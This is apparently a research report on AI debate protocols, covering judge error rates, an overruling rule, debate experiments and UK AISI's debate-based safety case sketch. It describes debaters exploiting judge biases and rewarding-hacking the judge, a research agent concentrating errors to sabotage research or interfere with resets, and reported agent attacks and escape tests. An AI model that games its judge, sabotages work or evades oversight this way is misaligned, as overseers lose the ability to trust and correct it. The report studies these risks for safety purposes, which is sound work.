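Bob chooses a classifier *R*, which labels every possible question 1 (overrule) or 0 (leave alone). If the debate puts a question *x* to the judge and *R*(*x*) = 1, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The classifier has to satisfy

P<sub>*x*∼μ</sub>[*R*(*x*) = 1] ≤ ε

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors. The post doesn't prove this, but a vote shows how it works.

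Suppose a claim holds if at least 50 of 99 papers support it, the 99 questions about these papers are equally likely under μ, and ε is 10%. Bob can then overrule up to nine answers. If only 45 papers support the claim but the judge wrongly counts nine more, Alice has 54 and would win an ordinary debate. Here, Bob corrects those nine answers, so Alice's count drops to 45 and she loses.

An honest Alice has to withstand the same power. If 66 papers support her claim and the judge gets them all right, a dishonest Bob can overrule nine of those answers, which leaves her with 57, and she wins. But if the judge has already wrongly rejected nine of the 66, overruling nine more leaves her with 48, and she loses. To be certain of winning, she needs 68 supporting papers. So her argument must hold up even if the judge gets up to a fraction ε of the answers wrong and Bob overrules up to another ε.

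The rule lets Bob replace answers whether or not they were really wrong. Designers don't have to find the judge's biases, because Alice's argument must survive every possible set of errors within the limit, and the real errors are one of those sets. But Bob also defeats some true claims, so his victory means only that the judge's possible errors could account for Alice's conclusion. To settle a yes-or-no question, developers could run one debate in which Alice defends "yes" and another in which she defends "no", and treat the question as unresolved if she loses both.

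The requirement resembles the robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate*. In that paper, the changed answers are Alice's misreports, which the verifier can expose by asking the judge, whereas here the errors come from the judge.

Arguments in which every step must be true do badly under this rule. If a contract has 1,000 passages of equal weight, an ε of 0.1% is enough for Bob to reject one passage, and therefore the whole contract. An argument that rests on one decisive question also does badly unless that question alone has a weight above ε. Li and colleagues' protocol accepts such an argument because a checker knows where to look, but this doesn't help if the judge may be wrong about that question.

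Realistic debaters have limited computing power, so Bob can overrule only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. "Questions about statistical significance" is such a set, but thousands of unrelated questions may not be. Irving thought one could probably still prove something meaningful about limited debaters, though he wasn't confident. Prover-estimator debate limits the debaters' computing power, but it takes the judge's answers as the truth.

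### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters ask

The rule is incomplete until designers choose the distribution μ. UK AISI considers a *natural* distribution, which might consist of the questions people normally receive, and the *induced* distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

A judge's error rate on ordinary questions can be very different from its error rate on the questions debaters bring to it. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but 80% of the questions that trained debaters bring come from that 1%. The judge is then wrong on at least 80% of the questions in debates, so debate without the overruling rule is unsafe even though the assumption of a low error rate holds for ordinary questions.

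Training can produce this kind of concentration quickly. Suppose 0.1% of Alice's questions are at first of a kind that the judge gets wrong, and each training update raises the odds of that kind by 5% because asking such questions wins debates. After 236 updates, they make up 99% of her questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that optimising AI agents that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

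A designer could still use an error rate measured on ordinary questions if they knew how much the distribution of questions in debates could differ from the ordinary one. If no set of questions is more than *K* times as common in debates as among ordinary questions, the judge's error rate in debates is at most *K*ε. In the version of Li and colleagues' protocol with ρ = 4 and three levels, where software draws the subclaims, the judge's error rates in honest and dishonest debates had to add up to less than 1/64. A judge who is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary questions is guaranteed to meet that condition only if *K* is below 7.8. In the training example, the bad kind of question becomes 7.8 times as common after 43 updates.

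The overruling rule changes what goes wrong, depending on how designers measure ε. If the remaining 20% of the debaters' questions are ones the judge gets right, the two options compare as follows:

| Questions used to measure ε | Judge's error rate on them | Share of the debate's answers Bob can overrule when ε is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 1% | Up to 80% |
| Questions from trained debaters | 80% | 1% |

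The assumption is true for ordinary questions, and Bob can name exactly the 1% that the judge gets wrong. He may then correct the judge whenever the debate reaches one of them, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from these errors. But the power to overrule the judge makes Bob too powerful against some honest arguments. If all the judgments relevant to a specialised research question make up less than 1% of ordinary questions, he can overrule all of them, even if the judge is right every time.

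With the debaters' own questions, Bob can't do that, but the assumption is false, so he can correct only one in 80 of the judge's errors and Alice can still use the rest. Raising ε to 80% would make the assumption true, but Bob could then overrule 80% of the answers, which would defeat almost any argument.

Developers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. In both cases, the judge's error rate remains an assumption. The induced distribution also changes as the debaters learn. If Bob learns to overrule the judge's answers to one kind of question, Alice learns to use another kind, and any error rate measured before then is out of date.

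Wei Dai, a commenter on UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worried about the same shift. A person who faces a type of question they have never considered may give a confused answer or need a long time to respond, and a debater might find an unusual input that manipulates them. Irving replied that he was looking for protocols that report uncertainty when the debaters' questions differ too much from natural ones. He acknowledged that this wouldn't be competitive if the questions people most need AI advice on all fall outside the natural range. One partial remedy is to write formal specifications for some of the work, have people check the specifications by answering familiar questions, and then let software replace the judge for that work.

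Irving also thought that people might recognise the limits of their judgment without knowing what lies beyond them. Physicists began to notice where Newtonian physics fails long before they had relativity or quantum theory. A debater could similarly argue that a question lies outside the range where people's judgment has proved reliable. Developers would get no answer to that question, but this is safer than getting a wrong one. Dai was less hopeful about philosophical questions, where people tend to accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He also noted that formal theories of reasoning and decision-making give wrong answers to some questions, and that nobody can formally characterise the domain where they are right.

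### A frozen copy of Bob

Even with μ settled, Bob can't write down his classifier. For questions 1,000 bits long, a complete list of labels would have 2<sup>1000</sup> entries.

Bob also can't decide which answers to overrule as the debate goes along. A recursive debate ends on one leaf. If ε is 1% and the tree has 970,299 equally likely leaves, Bob may overrule the judge on 9,702 of them. If he could wait to see which leaf the debate ended on, he would claim it was one of the 9,702 and win every time.

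UK AISI suggests a form of cross-examination, in which a saved copy of Bob acts as the classifier. The post calls this copy Cliff.

1. The debate begins with a question, and the system saves a copy of Bob before any argument takes place.
2. To find out whether Bob may overrule the judge on some question *y*, the system asks Cliff. It restores him to his saved state each time, so his answer can't depend on what he has said before or on how the debate has gone.
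3. The system draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate, knowing what Cliff would do. If the debate puts a question to the judge that Cliff rejects, Bob sets the answer.

Step 3 doesn't use the judge's time, because it needs only Cliff's decisions. With 100,000 sampled questions and a true rejection rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.03 percentage points. The step requires developers to sample from μ, which is difficult if μ is a natural distribution they don't know.

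The freeze stops Bob from inventing objections after seeing Alice's argument, but it also takes away information he could use honestly. If he could see her whole argument first, he would only have to find the judge's errors that support it. Cliff sees the main question and then one possible judge question at a time, so he needs a policy that covers every error Alice might exploit without rejecting more than ε of all questions.

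Correcting most of the judge's errors may not be enough. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of questions and Cliff recognises 90% of these errors. Alice knows what he will reject, so she can look for an argument that relies on the remaining 0.1% of questions. If she finds one, she wins every time, even though Cliff recognises most of the judge's errors. She may not find one if she and Cliff are copies of the same model with the same blind spots, but she has the whole debate to search, and training rewards her for finding one.

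Irving acknowledged that Cliff might have to think out a lot in advance, which could be very hard. He considered building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree. For instance, if Alice splits a claim in two, Bob could allow half of his rejections on each side and save a new copy for whichever side the debate enters.

A problem arises because the two sides can lead to the same question, such as whether a certain survey was representative. A copy saved on the left might reject this question while one saved on the right accepts it, so the judge's answer would count in one place and not in the other. Bob would then no longer be correcting a single, consistent set of errors. Counting the question separately on each side would also use his allowance twice for one error. Irving didn't know how to solve this.

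### How to choose ε

Dai objected in a comment on UK AISI's post that there seems to be no way to verify ε by experiment, because many of the questions that developers want people to judge have no known answers. If the answers were known, and a judge correctly answered all 299 questions in a random sample from μ, we could be 95% confident that the judge's error rate was below about 1%.

Irving gave two replies. The first was that more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, sometimes yield more accurate answers. Developers could compare the judge with such a team, provided they know μ. This would reveal the judge's errors that the team avoids, but not those they share. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time and the team makes half of the same mistakes, the judge's mistakes add only 2.5% to the measured error rate. The shared mistakes are the more worrying ones because they include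 errors that extra care doesn't remove.

Irving's second suggestion was to set ε as high as possible while keeping debate competitive. Developers would choose a type of task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the debates stop making progress, and then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to need the same approach for many safety settings that reduce capability.

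This procedure measures how much error useful arguments can withstand, but not how much error the judge makes. If progress stops at an ε of 3% and the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, the system will work well but won't be safe. The procedure also depends on a strong Bob. A poorly trained Bob won't find the most damaging answers to overrule, so developers will think their arguments are more robust than they are.

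The safety case sketch leaves similar gaps. Developers can compare people's judgments with the truth in domains such as mathematics, but the result may not carry over to questions nobody can verify. For those questions, developers can test whether people show known biases, but the tests would miss unknown ones. The sketch also doesn't specify how low systematic error must be. Under the overruling rule, it would be low enough if Alice's honest arguments could survive both the errors and Bob's changes.

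### The halting problem

Dai's other objection was that the rule might eliminate almost every argument. He replaced the human judge with an oracle for the halting problem, which can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm can do this for every program. Let the main question be whether some program *T* halts, and let μ be the uniform distribution over programs.

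Alice could ask the oracle about *T*, or about other programs whose behaviour would reveal whether *T* halts, such as one that runs *T* and then prints a word. But these are a tiny fraction of possible programs. If they are 1,000 bits long and each must begin with the same 200-bit code for *T*, they make up 2<sup>−200</sup> of all programs of that length, or about one in 10<sup>60</sup>. Bob can put them all in his set and reverse every relevant answer. Alice can then win only if she can prove without the oracle that *T* halts.

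Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy is to human judgment, but the problem it raises is serious for specialised questions. A claim about how one unusual AI system behaves may depend on a few judgments that hardly bear on anything else. A claim supported by many ordinary kinds of evidence is harder to defeat, because Bob would have to overrule a larger share of μ. The uniform distribution makes the analogy especially pessimistic, since it puts nearly all the weight on questions that no one would ask, but any broad μ gives little weight to each narrow topic.

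The objection also assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the main question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Designers could make him choose before he knows which program is under debate. A dishonest Bob would then have to spread his allowance over all the programs that might come up, and could spoil the evidence about only a small share of them. An honest Bob would lose nothing in principle, because the set of questions the judge gets wrong doesn't depend on the main question. But in practice he would have to know the judge's errors on every topic in advance, which requires even more foresight than Cliff needs in the post.

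### A judge swayed by tone

Steiner objected that, in prover-estimator debate, Alice can exploit a judge who is swayed by the tone of a claim. In his comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, he considered whether Bob could defend himself by predicting the judge's probabilities and stating those, but concluded that this fails because the judge's probabilities may be inconsistent with one another.

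For example, "nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies" describe the same result. Suppose the judge calls the first statement true 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time. Alice makes a claim about this result, Bob estimates its probability, and Alice then chooses one of the two statements as the only subclaim. If Bob's estimate is below 55%, she says it is too low and uses the first statement. If it is higher, she says it is too high and uses the second.

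Bob can't avoid a loss by changing his estimate. If he moves to the judge's figure for the subclaim, he contradicts his first estimate and Alice gains from the consistency check. If he keeps his first estimate, she gains when the judge answers. Even his best first estimate, 55%, is 25 points away from whichever figure she chooses, so she gains on average at least a quarter of the stakes in the round where she chose the wording, whether or not her claim is true.

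Irving agreed that such a bias can make even the full tree unsafe. He suggested that a protocol robust to some classes of systematic error might take over part of the burden, and pointed to the overruling proposal.

The rule helps more with tone bias when the bias is rarer. Tone is easy to recognise, so Cliff could pick out the affected claims without much foresight. If only heavily loaded wordings mislead the judge and they make up 0.5% of μ, an ε of 1% is enough for Bob to correct them all. But if tone sways the judge to a wrong answer on 30% of questions, the assumption fails for any small ε, and Bob can't correct most of the errors.

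Once designers know about such a bias, they may not need Bob to correct it. They could show the judge each question in both a cheerful and a grim wording, and accept an answer only if the judge gives it both times. Biases the designers don't know about are harder to handle. The rule lets Bob correct them in principle, but he has to recognise them first.

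## Experiments on judges' errors in debates

The overruling rule requires an estimate of how often a judge is wrong. Researchers have measured this in a fair number of debates, and they often know which kind of answer misled the judge. They can rarely tell whether a debater caused the error, because the debaters usually had no training against the judge and no information about its weaknesses.

### AI judges checking a stronger model's answers

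In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky and colleagues had weaker AI models judge whether a stronger model's answers were correct on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The judges saw each problem and answer in full, and the researchers could check every verdict against test cases or a stored solution.

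Alice wrote an answer and argued for it. Bob, played by the same model, said whether he agreed and why. The baseline, called consultancy, left Bob out. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

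| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

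The first three gains are statistically significant, although the larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, debate reduced the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the rate at which they rejected right answers roughly unchanged.

In the three successful pairs, Bob was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what he said. In the other two pairs, Bob was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise his objections instead of checking them. Since both of these pairs lacked both conditions, the data aren't enough to tell which one matters more.

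The successful judges ended up within three points of Bob's score. They had largely adopted his opinion, including his mistakes, which were mostly failures to object to a wrong answer. Nobody had trained Bob to win, so these mistakes were not strategic. If Bob is rewarded for defeating Alice, he has a reason to object to everything, as he learned to do at Google DeepMind. The judge would then learn much less from his opinion.

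### People and AI models with false beliefs

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) studied false beliefs that judges hold before a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges, who included 507 people across five experiments, chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. About half of them started with a false general belief about the topic.

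Among people who judged alone, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the percentages suggest groups of 92 and 80 people, and at that size the 9-point difference in final accuracy between them could easily be chance. Combining several people's verdicts and weighting them by confidence gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

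Judges' confidence was a useful but limited guide to their accuracy. In the debate groups that Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the judgments. The errors among these very confident judgments made up about 18% of all errors. Developers who discarded every judgment below 85 would keep these errors, and a debater who knew which questions produce them could exploit them.

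Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. When the judges' instructions included false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Discussion among judges helped only when the panel combined different models. Mixed panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, presumably because their members shared fewer mistakes.

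In every debate, one side deliberately defended a falsehood. But Carro and colleagues didn't tell the debaters what the judge believed, so the dishonest debater couldn't target judges who were already inclined to agree, or the particular belief that made them agree. The study therefore measures judges' systematic errors, and how well debate corrects them, when neither debater knows what those errors are.

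### What a single adviser can do

The usual baseline in these studies is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge. A judge's accuracy in consultancy depends heavily on how much the judge trusts the adviser. If the adviser defends the true statement half the time, a judge who always sides with the adviser will be correct 50% of the time. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition were about that accurate.

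Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue about a text that the judge couldn't see, and both found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped less consistently when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out a problem with one of the earlier comparisons, in which the AI judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right about 90% of the time when the adviser defends the right answer, but only about 10% when the adviser defends the wrong one. In a debate, both answers have an advocate, so the judge can't choose between them by trusting whoever speaks. Some of debate's apparent advantage therefore came from the judge being too trusting of a lone adviser.

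In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained both the debaters and a better-calibrated judge. According to the talk, debate was still the only method under which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. The judge could see only the passages that the debaters quoted, so some of this improvement may have come from better quotations rather than better arguments.

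### Debaters who exploit the judge's weak points

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing strategic error by rewriting speeches to exploit particular biases. Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side had exploited a bias. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time.

The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the new wording. This could make the tricks look stronger than they are. In a live debate, Bob could have told the judge that Alice's jargon added nothing. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so some of this difference may be due to the stories themselves rather than to speaking order.

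Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) measured the effect of selection more directly. A model wrote 50 answers to each question, and a weaker model, acting as judge, estimated how likely each was to be correct. When the researchers took one answer at random, they encountered the judge's errors by accident, but when they took the highest-scoring of 20, they favoured answers that the judge overrated.

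On programming problems, stronger selection among answers made the judge accept more of them, but fewer of the accepted answers were correct. Only the way of choosing an answer changed; the judge, the pool of answers, and therefore the judge's errors stayed the same. Adding a critique from Bob removed the effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no clear further difference.

Of existing work, this probably comes closest to comparing accidental and strategic error, but selection also favors answers that are actually better. On ARC puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. The measured change is therefore the sum of the two effects. The main runs also covered only 28 questions.

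Kenton and colleagues used the same judge throughout training, so any decline in its accuracy must have come from changes in the answers it saw. Such a decline is good evidence of strategic error, and it occurred when they trained Alice without a Bob. She learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic, and did so in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete.

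Debate delayed this and raised Alice's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when her reward came from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured, but he learned slowly. They suggest this was because the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback was too noisy.

*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a run in which Bob misled the judge more than Alice did. The debaters argued about competition mathematics, and a much smaller model judged them. Bob learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version of the game, he sometimes agreed with Alice and then attacked her in the last turn, when she could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but Alice's accuracy kept rising.

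One possible explanation is that Bob's attacks lowered every solution's chances, but correct solutions still did better than wrong ones, so Alice had a reason to improve. If so, a strategic error does less damage to training when it affects right and wrong answers alike. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers warn that they put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

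### Arguments too short to hide a flaw

None of these experiments shows what happens when a flaw is too well hidden for either debater to find. The debates in Carro and colleagues' study contain at most 600 words, and a Bob who checks a programming solution can read all of it. Elasky and colleagues say that the problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format. In their successful pairs, verdicts after Bob's first message matched those after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so longer exchanges made little difference.

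Guan and Hou, whose models barely learned to play prover-estimator debate, propose waiting to test deep arguments with hidden flaws until the judge answers reliably, the subclaims are coherent and Bob is well calibrated. Before then, a bad estimate from Bob could mean either that Alice hid a flaw from him or that he can't estimate probabilities.

Choosing the judge is also difficult. Researchers want a judge much weaker than the debaters, to imitate a person supervising a more capable system. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a weak language model may be so bad at following arguments that the training signal becomes very noisy. Accidental errors could then hide strategic ones. A stronger judge makes fewer errors of both kinds, so researchers need more debates to study them.

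To count a judge's errors, researchers also need questions with known answers, so they use mathematics, code, puzzles and detective stories, which are unlike the questions debate is meant for.

### How high the standard should be

Part of the disagreement about this research is over what an experiment has to show. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she favours well-trained, informed human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wants researchers to ask whether debate got "the correct answer with very high reliability", not whether it beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

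This report's own calculation supports her point about numbers. An experiment needs about 390 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%. If 29 independent debates all end correctly, that is enough to be 95% confident that accuracy is above 90%. With so few debates, researchers could spend more than ten times as much effort on each one. One wrong verdict would raise the required number to 46, so this approach works only if debate is very reliable.

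Irving agreed, saying that a high standard of this kind had set Barnes's trials apart from some of the later work and that he had recently emphasised this to Pfau. None of the accuracy figures for human judges in the 2026 studies comes close to 90%. Debate could still reach that level, since those judges were members of the public who read short transcripts, whereas Barnes has in mind trained people who spend a long time on each question.

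Researchers also disagree about whether debaters should have a reason to mislead. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, as in Elasky and colleagues' design, Bob may agree with Alice. A commenter objected that this was just a "scaffolded grader" and that research on oversight needs to test the adversarial case. The researchers accepted that their debates weren't adversarial and said they wanted to test competitive versions under optimisation, although this might be expensive.

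Elasky and colleagues let the debaters choose their positions for a good reason. If a lone adviser has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, the baseline becomes artificially weak and debate looks better than it should. Their design works for testing whether a second opinion gives more accurate rewards today, but a study of strategic error needs at least one debater who gains from the judge's mistakes.

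### The same errors with and without a debater who knows them

A direct test would give the judge the same errors in two groups of debates and vary only what a debater knows about those errors. The following design is original to this report.

1. The researchers collect 10,000 small questions with known answers. For example, each could ask whether one function in a large program does what its description says.
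2. Software plays the judge. It answers correctly except on 100 questions chosen at random, which it always gets wrong.
3. In one group of debates, the dishonest debater receives the list of those 100 questions. In the other, the dishonest debater receives a list of 100 questions chosen at random, with the same instructions.
4. The researchers record who wins and whether the debate ended on a question that the judge gets wrong.

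The second list keeps the groups comparable, because having a list of promising questions might change how a debater argues. Since the judge's errors are the same in both groups, any difference in how often the dishonest debater wins comes from the debater knowing where the errors are.

If Alice builds her argument from 99 of the 10,000 questions without knowing the judge's errors, it will contain about one that the judge gets wrong. If she knows the errors, the judge could be wrong on all 99, provided that enough of the errors bear on her claim. Bob can exploit the list of errors only when he chooses where the debate goes next, so researchers should test each role separately. They should also test a version where software draws the subclaims, which ought to remove most of Bob's advantage but leave Alice's.

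The share of debates that end on one of the 100 errors also measures how far a debater can concentrate a judge's mistakes. Even a modest effect would be easy to detect, because about 285 debates in each group give an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from a rate of 5%, and none of the debates needs a human judge.

Giving a debater the list shows how much damage knowing the judge's errors can do, but not whether a debater would learn them through training. To test this, the researchers could keep the same 100 errors throughout a training run and tell neither debater about them. In a second run, they would draw 100 new errors for every debate, so that the debaters couldn't learn them. If dishonest answers win more often as training continues in the first run but not in the second, a debater has learned where the judge is weak from the reward alone.

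Researchers can't make people give wrong answers on demand, but they can use the mistakes people already make. Carro and colleagues' method is almost ready for this because it records each judge's beliefs before the debate. In one group of debates, researchers could show the judge's beliefs to the debater who defends the false statement. In a second group, they could show that debater another judge's beliefs. A third group, in which the debater sees no beliefs, would show whether the other judge's beliefs had misled the debater.

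The software version could also include flaws that neither debater can find. If the researchers multiply two large primes, they know which range contains a factor of the product, even though the debaters can't work it out. They can then label every subclaim in Alice's argument as true or false, and tell whether she won because the flaw was hidden or because the judge got the last question wrong.

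## A safety case that tolerates some errors

A system trained by debate will still give some wrong answers, however well researchers test debates. Before developers use such a system, they need a reason to believe that those errors are tolerable. In May 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched a safety case for UK AISI to provide such a reason. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting, and the idea comes from other safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

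The sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent runs in an offline datacentre, where developers send it questions. It works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the agent, which can't run code, answers developers' questions in conversation and needs its own safety case.

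### The four claims

1. *Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.* Alice and Bob are close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy. Errors remain if training gets stuck somewhere worse, or if the debaters never try some of the winning strategies.
2. *An agent that plays well is usually right.* Near equilibrium, it makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Obfuscated arguments, unstable arguments and systematic errors by the judge can all make the true fraction higher.
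3. *The agent stays about as accurate in use.* Its error rate never rises above a slightly higher limit, ε. Unfamiliar questions could push it over, and so could an agent that behaved well only because it was in training.
4. *An error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm.* This fails if a few errors in the right places are enough.

UK AISI doesn't think anyone could make a strong case along these lines with current techniques. For the first claim, it notes that computers can quickly solve games of this type when all the strategies fit in a table, but the strategies of two neural networks don't. The second claim is complicated because the judge in the sketch is a model that imitates human judges. Errors can arise because people are wrong about the world or because the model imitates them inaccurately. The model might even misrepresent them deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

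The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, and debate can't ensure this for every question. The theorem for prover-estimator debate limits errors only on average, and Li and colleagues' guarantee for every question holds only if the judge is right about the last subclaim. So we can expect at most an agent that is honest on most questions, and the fourth claim has to cover the rest.

### Low stakes and continued training

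Under Paul Christiano's definition, which UK AISI adopts, a setting is low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage. Suppose one decision can do at most *L* harm and developers retrain the agent every *k* decisions. The agent can then do up to roughly *kL* harm before it is retrained, and for the setting to be low-stakes, *kL* has to be small compared with everything at stake.

With a perfect reward, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with using an aligned system, grows no faster than *Lk*√*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. If debate still lets through a fraction ε′ of errors, the bound has a second term:

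total loss = O(*Lk*√*T* + *L*ε′*T*)

Suppose *k* is 10 and ε′ is 1%. Ignoring constant factors, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, and after 100 million the second is ten times as large as the first. (The figures here and in later examples are illustrative and don't come from the sketch.) With continued training, the first term becomes negligible by comparison, but the second keeps growing as long as the judge rewards some wrong answers.

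During deployment, developers use debate to check everything the agent does, for example by asking whether an action is the right next step, and they continue to train the agent with the same reward as before. An agent that planned to behave well only until training ended would therefore never reach the point at which it planned to stop.

The finished paper gets a stricter test. A "checker" version of the model debates it *n* times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. This helps against chance errors, but a paper that relies on a mistake the judge always makes will pass however large *n* is.

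Responding faster to bad actions also helps. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines include a live monitor that can automatically pause a training run before it leads to harm. This could reduce the number of bad actions before anyone intervenes, though only for actions the monitor recognises. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and the debate sketch needs both at once.

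### One hundred wrong answers in ten thousand

Suppose the agent gives 10,000 answers and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. Twenty of the answers bear on a critical decision, such as whether a new model is safe to release, and the company will decide wrongly if at least five of the 20 are wrong.

If the errors fall at random, an average of 0.2 land among the critical answers, and the chance that five or more land there is about 1 in 800,000. If the agent chooses where to be wrong, it can ruin the decision with five of its 100 errors, and the other 95 could ruin another 19 decisions of the same kind.

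The agent is 99% accurate in both cases, so a guarantee about average accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Testing a random sample wouldn't distinguish them either, because 300 answers would include about three wrong ones in both cases. Developers would have to know which answers were critical and test those separately.

Nobody can tell where the judge's errors are or what they would lead to, so UK AISI's safety case sketch treats every remaining error as if a maximally competent saboteur had chosen it. Developers estimate *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research, and argue that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

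A limit on the average error rate doesn't quite establish this. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and *Z* is 50. Independent errors would average ten per run and practically never reach 50. But the agent could take 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the rest, which would keep the average at ten and let it succeed in 20% of its runs. To keep successful sabotage below one run in 1,000 however the errors are distributed, developers would need an error rate below 0.005%, or one action in 20,000. Retraining partway through a run would interrupt the bad actions that debate catches, but an agent that knows the judge's weaknesses would choose ones that debate misses.

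Longer runs make the requirement stricter, because a run with ten times as many actions and the same *Z* needs a tenth of the error rate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

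*Z* can also fall over time, because continued training may make the agent more capable and give it more harmful actions to choose from. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for treating them too much as justifications written after development ends. In established practice, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life. For the debate sketch, this would mean re-estimating *Z* as the agent improves.

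The calculation also assumes that runs can't work together. If they can, ten runs with five bad actions each are as dangerous as one run with 50. Resetting the datacentre removes the agent's notes to itself, but copies of the same model may make the same choice without communicating. The agent might also interfere with the reset. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to escape and to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

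### Are the remaining errors the harmless ones?

Treating every error as the worst possible one may be too pessimistic. UK AISI suggests that people may be less likely to misjudge more harmful actions, in which case the errors that debate misses would be mostly inconsequential. OpenAI has some similar evidence from monitoring, though not from debate. It replayed a small set of cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards added. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and that all the ones they missed were of low severity. But the company had designed the safeguards after studying failures like these, and the model had no chance to adapt to them. The result is therefore weak evidence about errors that a model chooses because they go undetected.

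What developers count as an error also matters. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's guidelines and wanted a bad action to count as an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts it, even if something prevents it. In the 10,000-answer example, blocked attempts at the 20 critical answers would be some of the best evidence that the errors weren't accidental. A company that recorded only completed harm would discard that evidence.

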